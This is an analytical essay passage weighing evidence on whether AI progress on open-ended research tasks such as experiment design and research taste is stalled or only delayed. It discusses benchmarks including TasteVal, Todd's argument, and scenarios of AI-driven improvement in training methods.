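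Judgment lags in other tests too. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in the same areas went on to study. The agents often found the right general direction but not the concrete approaches that people pursued, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. But this measures resemblance to human choices, so a good idea that nobody has pursued would count as a miss.

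### Is open-ended work stuck or only behind?

Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that critics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. On one benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. In another test, which involves rating philosophical arguments, models are on course to match experts in the first half of 2028. Todd also expects some skills learned on verifiable tasks to carry over to other tasks.

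A growing gap is compatible with Todd's view. Suppose scores on verifiable tasks are 5, 50, 95, 99 and 99 in successive years, and scores on open-ended tasks follow the same path two years later. The gap reaches 90 points in the third year, then falls to 49 in the fourth and 4 in the fifth. During the first three years, the gap would widen whether progress on open-ended tasks was stalled or only delayed. The speed of progress on open-ended tasks is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap.

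The best measurements of that speed come from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests one part of research taste, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Each of its eight tasks gives the researcher an AI problem, such as choosing pretraining data, and up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researcher describes experiments in words, and a separate AI model, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results. The researcher's programming skill therefore has little effect on the score.

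Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They score a model by how much less computing it needs to reach the same result. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

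The quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts' final scores, has doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Models now reach an expert's level much faster than they used to, but their ability to go beyond it has improved only steadily.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the submissions by how original their methods were. It found none with a component that was new to the literature, but the human experts' submissions contained none either. The tasks were short and small, which left little opportunity for invention, so the result does not show that people are more inventive.

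TasteVal's tasks are deliberately easy to verify. To see how much this mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. Four tasks are too few for statistical confidence, but both multipliers fell by a similar proportion, as we would expect if unclear goals set AI back by a fixed amount without slowing its progress. This favors Todd's reading, at least for research with experiments. TasteVal does not measure how well models choose which problems are worth solving, so the result is little evidence about that skill.

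### From a narrow ability to a general one

All three routes take for granted that AI becomes general by acquiring more abilities. It could also begin with one. An AI that was good only at AI research might help to produce a general system in a few steps:

1. The AI searches for better training methods, using a measure that a computer can check, such as how much data a model needs to reach a given score.
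2. It finds a method that learns more from the same data.
3. Developers use the method to train models in areas where the first AI was weak, such as law or management.
4. The new models are better at AI research too, and the cycle repeats.

Todd thinks finding better learning algorithms is probably a verifiable task, so it could happen in as little as a year. If he is right, AI could use its strength at verifiable work to overcome its weakness at open-ended work. A forecaster who watched only AI's weakest domain would see little change until the new algorithms arrived.

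Whether the cycle speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of AI's efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling lets AI do research twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 9 months (12 × 1.5 / 2) and the third less than 7. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI is doing research faster.

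Experiments could slow the cycle down, because faster researchers still have to wait for computers to run them. Better taste in choosing experiments would help, since halving the number a researcher needs helps as much as doubling their computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, and the model's probability that better taste alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, which assumes that taste improves as fast in large projects as in their small ones.

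Any part of the work that AI cannot speed up also limits the whole. If AI does 90% of the research ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the research as a whole is only about five times as fast. In step 3, a better learning method still needs something to learn from, and good feedback is scarce in the areas where AI is weak. A method chosen for doing well on checkable tasks may also work best on those tasks.

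Developers have already begun parts of this cycle. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic has said that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and Anthropic said in June that full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not happened. According to Newsroom America, a METR study in November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. A company can double its pace by doing known kinds of work faster, so the study's result does not show that AI can supply the new ideas.

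Supporters of each definition would read the main findings differently:

| Finding | Competence | Learning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores | Some of the remaining gaps may close together | Weak evidence, because training can raise all the scores without making models learn faster | What one would expect if a single predictor lay behind every skill, though separate training would look much the same |
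| FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% | One domain is well past the threshold, and the date still depends on the weakest | Hard to interpret without knowing how much similar mathematics the models had practiced | Only indirect evidence, since reinforcement learning can raise the score while loss stays the same |
| The better of two models achieved 15% of the gain from a human training method | A gap remains in an important kind of work | Bad news, because 3,000 hours of computing taught the models little that was new | The models could not foresee which new methods would work |
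| Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing of the best experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks | Expert level in one part of research, with the choice of problems untested | The most encouraging of the four, because models now learn more from each experiment | Less dramatic than it seems, since models' forecasts of experimental results have improved only gradually |
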